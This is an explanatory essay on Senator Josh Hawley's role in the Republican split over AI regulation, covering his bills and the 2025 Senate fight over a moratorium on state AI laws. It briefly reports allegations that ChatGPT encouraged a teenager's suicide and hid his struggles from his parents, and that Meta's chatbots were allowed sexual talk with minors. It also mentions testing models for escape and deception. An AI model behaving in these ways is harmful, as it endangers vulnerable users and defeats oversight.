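# Josh Hawley's place in the Republican split over AI regulation

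## The two Republican camps and how they formed

Josh Hawley, the senior United States senator from Missouri, is one of the leading Republicans who want government to restrain artificial intelligence (AI). He entered the Senate in 2019 after two years as Missouri's attorney general. He combines social conservatism with a populist suspicion of large companies. He wants people to be able to sue AI companies whose products hurt them, and federal officials to test the most powerful systems for serious dangers. These positions put him at odds with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas and with the technology investors who joined Donald Trump's coalition around 2024. The best known of those investors are David Sacks, Trump's first White House AI "czar", and Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

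Much of the quarrel is about preemption, which means a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject. Because the Constitution makes federal law supreme, Congress can, within its powers, either replace state AI rules with a national standard or block them without replacing them. A Republican can therefore favor a national standard and still fight a ban that puts nothing in the state rules' place. The state-law moratorium, a 2025 proposal to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, would have been such a ban, since Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

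The tech right, made up of investors and executives, wants companies to build AI fast with few rules. The populist right, Hawley's camp, puts workers, families and local communities ahead of large companies and distrusts big technology firms. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* puts Andreessen, Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel on the first side, with Cruz as their ally in Congress. On the second side it puts nationalists from Trump's older base: his former chief strategist Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Tucker Carlson and Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a congresswoman from Georgia.

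The tech right wants government to help with power supply and construction for data centers and to protect companies from state legislation, so it is not simply against government. The populist right wants courts, states and regulators to keep their power over the companies. Some people don't fit neatly into their camp. In 2024, for example, Musk supported a California bill that would have required developers to guard against catastrophic harm from large models, while Andreessen's firm opposed it.

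### The tech right's case

Andreessen laid out the philosophy in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), before the alliance with Trump. He argues that economic growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Of these, he says, only technology can sustain growth indefinitely, because rich societies are losing population and resources run into physical and political limits. He also disputes the complaint that inventors keep the gains. Citing the economist William Nordhaus, he says creators capture about 2% of a new technology's value and the rest goes to society. He argues that workers gain too, because markets pay people according to what they produce and technology lets them produce more.

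Andreessen expects AI to prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, so he calls deaths that result from holding it back "a form of murder".

Andreessen had made a more political argument a few months earlier, in the June 2023 essay that The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* summarizes. He wanted startups and big companies alike to build AI aggressively, but he warned against letting the big ones use exaggerated fears of AI to win rules that would shut out competitors. He said the greatest risk was that China would win "global AI dominance" and the West would not (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). He argued that China sees AI as a means of controlling its population and intends to spread that model abroad.

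Someone with Hawley's worries would find the step about wages the weakest part of the argument. Technology can raise workers' pay by making them more productive, but it may leave them with no pay if it does the whole job. A 98% share for society as a whole doesn't guarantee that any particular truck driver will benefit. Andreessen also rejects a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, working or not) because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals". Displaced workers would therefore have to find new jobs, and he is confident they will because he believes human wants have no limit.

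Sacks turned this outlook into a case against state regulation, which he made most fully in a December 2025 post quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy site. A company may develop a model in one state, train it in a second, run it in a third and deliver it everywhere over national networks. Sacks called that "clearly interstate commerce", which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. States had proposed more than a thousand AI bills, and he expected fifty regimes that would often contradict one another. The day after Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, Sacks told Bloomberg that the burden would fall hardest on small firms (Insurance Journal, 2025).

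Sacks had a separate argument for conservatives such as Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, who feared losing the power to protect their citizens. He wrote that any laws Republican states pass against political bias in AI will achieve little while California has "the most market power", and that only a federal rule could prevent such bias. He added that states would keep their authority over child safety and local AI infrastructure. Some conservatives worried that a later Democratic administration would inherit the single national rule and could turn it against them.

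Competition with China was behind all of this. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Sacks said he worried that 1,200 different state laws could make America lose the AI race. *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that by June he put the American lead at only six to nine months. This is probably the tech right's best argument, because if the lead is that short, an approval process that delayed each new model by half a year could use up most of it.

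The complaint about state rules is weaker. The roughly 1,000 measures Sacks counted in December were proposals, and most bills die in committee. Startups also weren't the only ones seeking relief. Insurance Journal reported that OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz led months of lobbying before Trump's order.

Since leaving his White House job, Sacks has said more about what should restrain AI companies. In September 2026 he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He opposed giving them an antitrust exemption to do so, and he opposed a government approval process. He argued that the companies are already disciplined by market pressure and by product liability, the law under which injured people sue the makers of defective goods. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure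 their tech is safe*, published the same month, he said of public fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." He is closest to Hawley on lawsuits, but he offers liability as a reason to do without an approval process, whereas Hawley wants Congress to make suing easier and to have the government test models too.

### Cruz and the light-touch approach

Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, favors the light-touch approach, in which government places few binding duties on AI developers. He often cites the hands-off policy of the 1990s, under which the commercial internet grew, as the model.

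Cruz's own AI bill, the SANDBOX Act of September 2025, applies the idea to existing federal rules. In his opening statement at a hearing on Trump's AI plans (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz*), he presented the bill as a way to let people use AI in novel ways that outdated federal regulations may hinder. A company would ask the White House science office to waive or modify a particular rule for its product, and would have to explain the risks and how it planned to limit them. A waiver would last two years, and the company could seek to renew it. The bill left state laws alone, but Cruz sought to limit those through the state-law moratorium, which he strongly backed.

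Some Republicans favor light regulation but not preemption. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that she wants Texas to stay "a light touch regulation state". She also wrote an open letter urging the Senate to drop the moratorium, because it would have undone a child-protection law that her legislature had just passed.

### How the tech right joined Trump

Few of these investors were lifelong Republicans. Andreessen had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and in the manifesto he called techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", with followers on the left and the right. The encyclopedia entry *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* cites The New York Times for the claim that President Joe Biden's proposed minimum income tax on billionaires led Andreessen to switch to Trump. AI policy was another grievance. In October 2023 Biden had signed an executive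 order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government.

The switch became public in the summer of 2024. Sacks hosted a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home in June. Musk endorsed Trump in July and went on to spend more than $250 million on the election. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz announced their support within days of Musk's endorsement. That July's Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The investors wanted the repeal. The closing phrase contained no specific commitment, but a religious conservative could read it as a limit on the technology.

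Trump named Sacks his AI and cryptocurrency czar that December. According to Fortune (2024), Sacks joined as a special government employee, a status that capped his service at 130 days a year and did not require him to sell his investments, though conflict-of-interest rules still applied. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became an AI adviser under Sacks. The two groups distrusted each other before any vote on AI, and the older base objected before the new administration had begun. Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, attacked the choice of Krishnan, and Woolf connects the wider resentment to immigration, since technology companies rely on visas for skilled foreign workers.

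Sacks, a venture capitalist, gave up the czar's post on March 26, 2026, telling Bloomberg that his time as a special government employee had run out, Bose reported for Reuters. He now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology with Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and its members include Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. In October Trump gave the title of AI czar to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Duster (2026), in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*.

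### Hawley before 2025

Hawley was fighting technology companies well before Republicans split over AI regulation. As attorney general, he began investigating Google in November 2017. He subpoenaed Facebook the following April, after news that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook users' data. In the Senate, he made a proposal in 2019 that would have required the largest platforms to prove they moderated content without political bias in order to have legal immunity. In 2021 he published the book *The Tyranny of Big Tech*.

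That immunity comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which says a website does not count as the publisher of what other people post on it. A person defamed by a stranger on a social network can sue the stranger but usually not the network. The rule fits chatbots badly because the company's own system writes the answers, using patterns in text by millions of people. A company could still try to claim the immunity, and a family suing it might spend years in court over that question before a judge considered the harm itself.

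In June 2023 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, introduced a bill to deny Section 230 immunity in cases about generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound. The bill did not become law. That September the two senators published a broader framework for legislation. Companies building the most sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would need a license from an independent oversight body with the power to audit them. People harmed by AI could sue. The framework also called for export controls to keep advanced AI from China, so Hawley shared the tech right's fear of Beijing but favored a different response to it.

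Hawley was calling for AI licensing a year before Trump's new allies from Silicon Valley arrived, so he did not take up the issue to resist them. Licensing was easier to call for in 2023, when a Democrat was president and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested it to the Senate subcommittee that Blumenthal and Hawley led. Few powerful Republicans opposed Hawley's view then, but by 2025 the White House did.

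Hawley's reasons had changed little. *Hawley Calls for ‘Liberty and Prosperity-Enhancing’ Future at Tech Conference* (2025), from his Senate office, records him telling startup founders and policy experts that AI policy should let politicians "honestly" tell blue-collar workers that the technology will be good for them and their families. Andreessen thinks politicians can already say this honestly. Both men denounce monopolies, but Andreessen trusts the market to break them up, while Hawley urged fellow senators the same week as the conference to revive private lawsuits against the largest firms.

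### A mixed populist right

Hawley's allies do not all share his reasons or his support for federal regulation. Greene called the state-law moratorium a violation of states' rights, an objection that would apply equally to a federal ban on state laws unrelated to AI. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, made a similar argument in a letter that 16 other governors signed. The governors endorsed Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" and asked only to keep their power to protect their citizens. Paxton, a former teacher and school counselor, cares most about children. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee speaks for Nashville's musicians, who fear software that copies their voices. Bannon objected to leaving "tech bros" unregulated for a decade and, like Hawley, is very concerned about jobs.

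There is also a religious strand, which is itself divided. Joe Allen, who works with Bannon on the *War Room* podcast, told Woolf that building something greater than the human mind is among the "most blasphemous endeavors" a person could take up. A group of Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 took a much milder view. They wanted the AI revolution to speed up, as long as it did so responsibly. Allen and the ministers could both oppose a ban on state laws, but they seem less likely to agree on a federal licensing system, which a states'-rights conservative like Greene might well reject altogether.

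## What Hawley argues and what his bills would do

Hawley has made his case at length three times. In September 2025 he spoke to the National Conservatism Conference, a yearly meeting of the nationalist right. In June 2026 he gave the keynote at a gala of American Compass, a populist think tank, and a week later The Free Press, an online publication, ran his essay *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (2026). In it he calls AI a tool that is not "inherently a blessing or a curse" and worries about who controls it. He argues that AI is moving power to a few companies, that it threatens work which no government check can replace, and that chatbots are already hurting children, and he concludes that citizens should set the rules.

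### The argument

The conference speech is mostly about power. Hawley says that for twenty years technology companies' inventions have moved power "from us to them". He says phones addicted children, platforms recorded what people clicked and bought, and the companies sold the attention they captured. He expects AI to entrench the same people. He blames transhumanism, an ideology which holds that people should use technology to escape the limits of human life, including death. He quotes the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley emphasizes "a few of us". He thinks the movement has always served an elite, and he predicts a caste system in which genetically modified people rule everyone else.

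The caste system is the least convincing part of Hawley's argument. Building a chatbot doesn't lead to editing human genes, and many people who work on AI don't want to live forever. Hawley partly concedes this when he says AI serves transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe", but if their beliefs don't matter, his argument doesn't need Huxley. Faster, Please!, a newsletter that favors rapid growth, ridiculed him for claiming that AI is "mostly a transhumanist plot". Brad Littlejohn, who works for American Compass, gave a friendlier reading in *The right's looming war over AI*, a column for the Christian magazine WORLD, saying that Hawley had denounced an ideology without denouncing the technology. Hawley's worry about power doesn't depend on the ideology, since a company that replaces workers with software can keep some of the money it used to pay them. His 2026 essay doesn't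 mention transhumanism.

Hawley's argument about work is partly religious. The essay borrows the Puritan idea of a "calling", in which a job supports a family, builds a community and lets a person feel that he has earned a place in it. He thinks a universal basic income would deepen the problem because it would replace only the wages. Andreessen trusts the market to supply new jobs, but Hawley wants the law to protect existing ones. In the conference speech he said that only humans should drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts or advise on critical medical treatments. In June 2026 he told the Teamsters union that Congress should bar self-driving trucks from replacing commercial drivers, according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda*. Supporters of self-driving trucks answer that the trucks would be safer and that the industry is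 short of drivers.

His point about dignity is a good reason to doubt that a monthly payment can make up for a lost career, but a weaker reason to ban the machine. A driver may take less pride in a job that everyone knows exists only because the law forbids the alternative, and a driver who has lost his job needs rent money whatever work means to him. The essay is more moderate than the speech here, calling for government to find out what is happening in the job market and to "commit resources" to helping people adapt. None of the bills described below would pay for retraining, however.

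Hawley's argument about present harms focuses on children. He invited the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, to testify before the Senate subcommittee he chairs. Adam started using ChatGPT for homework and came to confide in it. His parents allege that it discouraged him from telling them he was struggling and coached him in how to kill himself. Other parents told the subcommittee similar stories. Hawley also cites a leaked Meta document that permitted the company's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with minors. The document is in one way stronger evidence than individual cases, which can't show how often a product fails, because it shows what the company had decided to allow. Hawley says in Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* that talking with such parents hardened his view that Congress must act.

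The essay opens in Festus, a Missouri town of about 14,000. Hundreds of residents came to question a planned $6 billion data center, the council approved it anyway, and voters then voted out every incumbent who was up for reelection. Hawley argues that the disputes over jobs, data centers and safety are all about who makes the rules, and he writes that "a country governed by experts is not a republic". Festus is a good example of local voters acting on their views, but it doesn't show how much Congress should decide for them. His main bill on dangerous AI would also depend heavily on government experts.

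In the passages of his gala speech that his office published in *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026), Hawley told his fellow Republicans to choose between being "the party of the boardroom" and the party of the worker, the family and the small town. He also said that AI, "left to itself", would gather power into the fewest hands the world has ever seen. Since he calls AI a tool, he presumably means that its owners will gather that power if nobody stops them.

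About 500 people heard the speech at the National Building Museum in Washington, The Dispatch reported. They included Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and senior aides to Vice President J.D. Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Vance and Rubio both have deep ties to American Compass. Hours earlier, Trump had signed an order asking AI companies to voluntarily let the government review new models before release. Hawley took care not to criticize Trump, but The Dispatch called the speech an "implicit indictment" of Vance's position on AI and his relationships with Silicon Valley investors. The published passages don't name Vance, and this is the reporter's inference. It is a reasonable one, because Hawley spoke against the party of the donor in front of Vance's staff.

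### Chatbots and children: the GUARD Act

Hawley introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 and rewrote it before the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously the following April. The new text, the *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026*, is strictest about "AI companions". It defines these as chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship or an emotional exchange and that also do at least one of three things: show attachment to the user, take part in emotional disclosures, or keep up a persona while posing as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity. A company that offers one would have to freeze existing accounts until it had checked that each user was an adult, repeat the check periodically and shut out anyone under 18. Asking for a birth date would not be enough, but the company could rely on an identity document or on age information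 already tied to a credit card, a phone's operating system or an app store account.

The bill would require every general-purpose chatbot to tell users at the start of each conversation that it is a machine and that it doesn't provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. It would also make it a crime for a company to offer the public a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to commit suicide, self-harm or violence. Each offense would carry a fine of up to $250,000.

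The Senate committee's print of the *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2026) shows both the deleted text and the new. Hawley's rewrite narrowed the bill's duties and raised its fines. The original would have required age checks for all chatbots, with fines of $100,000, and punished any company whose chatbot merely posed "a risk" of soliciting minors sexually.

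Critics still think the bill reaches too far. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, calls it a ban that tramples free speech and cuts parents out, and argues that companions can serve minors as tutors, coaches or therapists. Hawley replies that the bill does not ban children from chatbots. Under the bill's text, he is right about a program that only helps with algebra. But an ordinary chatbot may meet the definition of a companion if a teenager tells it about a breakup and it answers warmly for several weeks. A cautious company might then check everyone's age or keep minors out altogether. ITIF is right about parents, because the ban has no exception for those who consent.

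Civil liberties groups also warned that children could lose homework help and customer service chats, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill barring children AI chatbots*. The customer service example is weak because the bill exempts programs that can't talk about anything beyond a narrow purpose. Privacy is the harder problem, since adults would have to prove their age to use a lawful product, some of them with identity documents. The bill requires companies to collect as little data as possible, encrypt it, delete it when they no longer need it and never sell it. Those rules would reduce the damage from a leak, but they wouldn't help an adult who wants to talk to an AI companion anonymously.

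### The right to sue

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced with Hawley, would treat AI systems as products. An injured person could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or breaking an express promise. The developer would also be strictly liable for a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous, even if it had taken every possible care. In a design case, the plaintiff would normally have to show that there was a reasonable, safer alternative. A company that deploys someone else's system would be liable if it substantially changed or deliberately misused the system, or if the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. Neither company could use its terms of service to take away a customer's right to sue.

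This bill comes closest to Sacks's view that liability should discipline the companies, but it goes well past existing law. It would let people recover for emotional distress and damaged reputations, and let federal and state attorneys general sue. In a case over missing warnings, courts would presume that a danger was not obvious to a user under 18. The bill doesn't mention Section 230, so a company might still try to claim immunity under it. Hawley called for the full repeal of Section 230 in the conference speech.

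The bill also sets no minimum size for defendants. It covers nearly any software that makes predictions or recommendations, and a three-person startup that substantially modifies another firm's model would count as a developer. Large companies can insure against such suits more easily than small ones. The release from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, promises accountability without stifling innovation, but that doesn't really address the disadvantage to small companies. Lawyers at Barnes & Thornburg raised a separate fairness concern in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, because the act would apply to harms that happened before it became law, when companies could not have known the standard.

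A second bill, the *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025), would let people sue companies that train generative models on their information or copyrighted work without their express consent. Hawley, who introduced it with Blumenthal, called AI training "the largest copyright theft in the history of the world" in the conference speech. Each person who won could collect actual damages, three times the company's profits from the data or $1,000, whichever was greatest, and could also receive punitive damages. A company that trained on posts by a million people without their consent would owe at least $1 billion if they all sued and won.

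AI companies defend themselves mainly by pleading fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. *Senators Introduce Legislation to Curb Use of Personal Data and Copyrighted Works* (National Law Review, 2025) says the bill would make that defense meaningless. Musicians and novelists would gain bargaining power. But the companies most able to pay them are the kind of giants Hawley wants to weaken, and startups might have to train on much less. The bill is also broader than its title suggests. It covers uses other than training AI, so a shop that analyzed its customers' purchases without their express consent could also be liable.

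Both bills, like the GUARD Act, would set a federal minimum and let states keep or pass stronger laws. This would protect the states' power, but companies would still have to follow different rules in different states, whereas Sacks wants one national rule to replace the states' separate ones.

### Layoffs and job forecasts

Hawley's mildest bill addresses AI's effect on jobs, the subject he describes in the most alarming terms. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which he introduced with the Democratic senator Mark Warner in November 2025, would make publicly traded companies and federal agencies report every quarter on how AI had affected their workforce. Under the bill's text, they would have to report how many people they had laid off substantially because of AI. They would also report on hiring, unfilled jobs and retraining, and the Labor Department would publish the results, as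 National Law Review's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) explains. The requirement could later extend to some privately held companies. The bill wouldn't stop employers from replacing workers, and it departs from the light-touch approach mainly by making reporting compulsory.

Hawley bases his case for it mostly on forecasts. In a statement from Senator Warner's office (2025), he said that experts expected AI to push unemployment as high as 10 to 20% within five years. Two months earlier, he had told the conference that one chief executive expected half of entry-level white-collar jobs to disappear over the same period. Both numbers match a warning that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave in May 2025, so Hawley's "experts" may be mostly Amodei. Amodei knows the technology well, but he also sells it, and predicting that it can do half the work of junior staff helps promote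 it. Hawley's essay also cites workers' fears, saying that nearly one in five think AI or automation is likely to replace them.

Employment figures can't yet show whether the forecasts are right, because the five years run until 2030. When he introduced the Clarity Act, Hawley also said that AI is "already replacing American workers". That claim is hard to check because the unemployment rate doesn't show why people are out of work. The rate could stay low even if AI replaced some workers, as long as other employers were hiring.

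Counting the layoffs that AI causes would come closer to an answer, but it would miss graduates whom companies never hire. Some employers may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The Clarity Act would help with the first problem by asking about jobs that companies leave unfilled. It would help less with the second, because employers would decide which layoffs AI had caused. A senators' letter that Senator Warner's office (2026) published in March 2026 suggests a useful addition, putting questions about AI in the government's regular labor surveys.

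### Data centers and electricity bills

Hawley presented the Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers (GRID) Act as a way to put into law Trump's January 2026 pledge that data centers would not raise electricity bills, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The *GRID Act* (2026) would apply to private data centers that draw 20 megawatts or more. Starting six months after it became law, new data centers could not take electricity from the public grid, even as backup. Existing ones would have ten years to leave the grid. Until then, each would need a yearly certificate from the energy secretary that it was not raising other customers' rates. If it was raising them, its owner could still qualify by paying to offset the effect. Violators would owe at least $1 million a day. Companies would also have to publish their water and power use, their land purchases and any subsidies from utilities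 or local governments, which would have answered several of the questions people asked in Festus.

E&E News, in *Trump wants to move on data centers. Not so much Congress*, called the bill one of the more aggressive on the subject. It is stricter than its purpose requires. A new data center could not use the grid even if its owner offered to pay the full cost of new lines and power stations, though an existing one could stay on for a decade by showing that it did no harm to ratepayers. Hawley argues in the essay that these companies can afford to supply their own power. Google surely can, but a smaller operator with a 25-megawatt building would find it much harder. In November 2026 Hawley went further and called for a data center moratorium.

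### Dangerous systems and China

Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program for the most powerful AI models. Their developers would have to take part, whereas cooperation is voluntary under Trump's June 2026 order. On request, developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). Testers would attack the models as a skilled criminal might, and look for signs that a system could escape human control, deceive its operators or help a foreign enemy build weapons. A developer that released a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

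The bill doesn't require a model to pass its tests. A developer that cooperated fully could release a system that had done badly on every one, so the bill is weaker than the licensing Hawley proposed in 2023. The department would report its findings to the developer and, within a year, send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, possibly including licenses. It would also have to draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and might escape their control. The bill lists nationalization as one option, which is about as far from the light-touch approach as a Republican senator has gone. Much of the testing would be classified, which may be sensible when the subject is weapons but would leave the citizens Hawley wants in charge dependent on experts.

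The bill defines a large system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations, a limit that spares small firms. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing, dangerous systems could fall below the limit and escape testing. The bill calls for the department's plan for permanent oversight to account for such gains in efficiency. The energy secretary could also propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted it.

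The tech right's main objection to any such program is that delay would hand the lead to China. Hawley's bill sets no waiting period, but it also sets no deadline for the testers, so a department that was slow to tell developers what taking part involved could delay a release for months. That would matter a great deal if the American lead is as short as Sacks says. In the conference speech, Hawley mentioned victory over China only as one of the things AI's promoters promise. His own response to China is a bill to ban trade in AI technology with it, which he introduced in January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed investors with a cheap and capable model. According to his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, the bill would also forbid American companies to do AI research with Chinese ones or to invest in Chinese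 AI.

Hawley justifies this bill's restrictions on American companies by citing the AI race with China, which the tech right cites as a reason to avoid restrictions. Gupta and Reddie (2025) argued in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill could stifle innovation and damage the American lead it was supposed to protect. The import ban is the most doubtful part. Keeping American technology and money out of China may slow a rival, but banning imports of Chinese AI could stop an American startup from building on a free Chinese model that its competitors in Europe and India could still use.

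## The fight over state AI laws and Hawley's allies in it

Hawley's bills would let states pass stronger rules, and in 2025 the states did most of the regulating of AI. They had nearly 100 AI laws in force that summer, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The moratorium on state AI laws would have stopped most of this regulation for a decade.

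The R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, proposed the moratorium on state AI laws in 2024. Cruz raised it at a Senate hearing in May 2025, and House Republicans put it in their version of the One Big Beautiful Bill, the 940-page tax and spending package that Trump wanted to sign by July 4. Greene admitted in June that she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the moratorium, and threatened to vote against the final version if the Senate left it in.

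### How a ban became a condition on money

The House text forbade states to regulate AI. That would not work in the Senate, where Republicans planned to use reconciliation, which lets budget bills pass by simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps measures that don't affect the budget out of such bills, and a ban on enforcing state laws has no obvious effect on federal spending. Cruz therefore made the ban a condition of receiving federal money, as The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* explains. A state could still regulate AI, but it would lose access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure.

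Divided evenly, that fund would give each state $10 million, which would hardly persuade California to give up its AI laws. States seemed to have much more to lose once Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, argued that a loophole in the wording put at risk all $42 billion of the federal broadband program, which helps bring internet service to rural areas. Advocacy groups quickly repeated her warning. Axios reported that tying the moratorium to broadband grants, which Cruz had done to satisfy the Byrd Rule, "backfired".

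The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, cleared Cruz's version on June 22, according to the law firm Mintz (2025), but the broadband warning led her office to scrutinize it further. The warning also gave Republicans from rural states a reason to object that had nothing to do with AI, because their states might lose broadband money.

### Four Republican votes

Republicans held 53 Senate seats and Democrats 47. If every Democrat voted for the amendment to remove the moratorium, four Republicans would give it a 51-vote majority. With only three, the vote would be tied and the amendment would fail unless Vice President Vance voted for it. The Texas Tribune named four Republicans as the moratorium's most ardent opponents: Hawley, Blackburn, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin.

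Hawley was among the first lawmakers who wanted to kill the measure outright, according to Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbied against it, who spoke to Woolf. In late June Hawley vowed on Bannon's *War Room* podcast to get the measure out of the bill and said that if that failed, he and his allies would come back with another bill to undo it. The next day Blackburn sent the Senate majority leader, John Thune, a letter setting out her objections. Hawley signed it too, according to two people who spoke to The Texas Tribune.

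Then Blackburn made a deal. On Sunday, June 29, she and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium from ten years to five and to exempt state laws that protected children online or people's names, images and likenesses. She dropped her plan for an amendment. In a statement that Axios (2025) published, she said the changes would preserve the progress that states like Tennessee had made. She also hoped that the deal would make Cruz likelier to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, a bill to make online platforms safer for minors, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

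Blackburn's change of position seemed to settle the matter. In *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, published in The Verge, Nguyen wrote that Republican leaders could do without Hawley's and Paul's votes. Hawley's opposition was firm, but the party had already allowed for it. Blackburn had more power over the result at that point because both sides thought they could win her vote.

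The deal exempted only state laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from software that copies their voices, could fail that test because it restricts something AI is especially good at. Americans for Responsible Innovation said the law would remain subject to the moratorium, in a statement Cantwell's staff included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis on Sunday night that also questioned whether the text would do what Blackburn wanted, and advocates sent it to Senate leaders on Monday.

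### The last day

On Monday morning Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who leads the advocacy group Article III Project, called Bannon and asked for the first hour of *War Room*. Davis thought the compromise was worse than the original. Bannon had assumed his audience could accept it if Blackburn could, but Davis changed his mind. They and their guests spent hours attacking the measure as "AI amnesty" and urging listeners to contact their senators. Davis told Nguyen that 3,000 people contacted senators a total of 9,000 times.

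Bannon also spoke to Blackburn directly and, by his account, promised her his audience's support and told her she did not have to compromise. Around 6 p.m. he announced on air that she had abandoned the deal. She confirmed it about two hours later, and at 9 p.m. she and Cantwell filed an amendment to remove the moratorium entirely. Susan Collins of Maine, a moderate Republican, then joined them. Nguyen calculates that Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and the Democrats already had 50 votes, so Collins gave them a majority even without Johnson.

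Republican staff members and technology lobbyists gave Bannon and Davis all the credit for the reversal. Blackburn's spokeswoman denied that Bannon had persuaded her. Both men stood to gain from claiming the victory, while a senator would not want to seem to take orders from a podcast host. Blackburn's explanation at the time partly supports her spokeswoman. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes her as saying that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". LawAI and the children's groups had been making that complaint since Sunday night. They probably gave her the reason to leave the deal, while Bannon made leaving safer by assuring her that Trump's base would approve.

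Trump could have made opposing the moratorium much riskier. He had reportedly blessed the compromise, and its supporters expected him to endorse it publicly during the night. Davis says he urged Trump's aides to stay out of it. Trump made no statement, so Republicans who might have voted for the moratorium out of loyalty to him had no reason to stick with it. After the vote, the White House said that Trump was "fully supportive" of the Senate's bill without the moratorium, according to Cheddar.

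At about 4 a.m. on July 1, 2025, the Senate adopted Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, voted to keep it. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium even though he had proposed it and had earlier told the Daily Caller News Foundation that any Republican who did so would be giving "a massive gift to communist China".

The 99 to 1 vote is therefore a poor measure of how many senators wanted states to regulate AI. Once the moratorium was certain to lose, voting for it would have angered governors and parents' groups without saving it. Axios (2025) reported that Cruz suggested a voice vote, which would have left no record of individual votes, but Blackburn asked for a recorded one. A better measure of the populists' strength in the Senate is the number of Republicans who opposed the moratorium while it still had a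 chance. The five who did were Hawley, Paul, Johnson, Blackburn and Collins. Collins is a moderate, and Blackburn had supported a version of the moratorium the day before.

Hawley was part of that small group from the start, but Blackburn led the amendment and Cantwell gave it Democratic backing. If Hawley had stayed with his party, the others might still have won, though with Johnson's vote uncertain they would have had little margin. He helped most by refusing to negotiate, so Cruz had to win over someone else.

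### What the allies wanted

The senators who defeated the moratorium did not agree on what should happen next. Johnson helped Hawley in June by opposing a ban on state laws, but he doubts that Congress could write good federal ones. He told Fox News in December 2025 that the country would be better off if Congress "passed a lot fewer laws". He is therefore unlikely to be much help with a bill that would set up a federal testing program.

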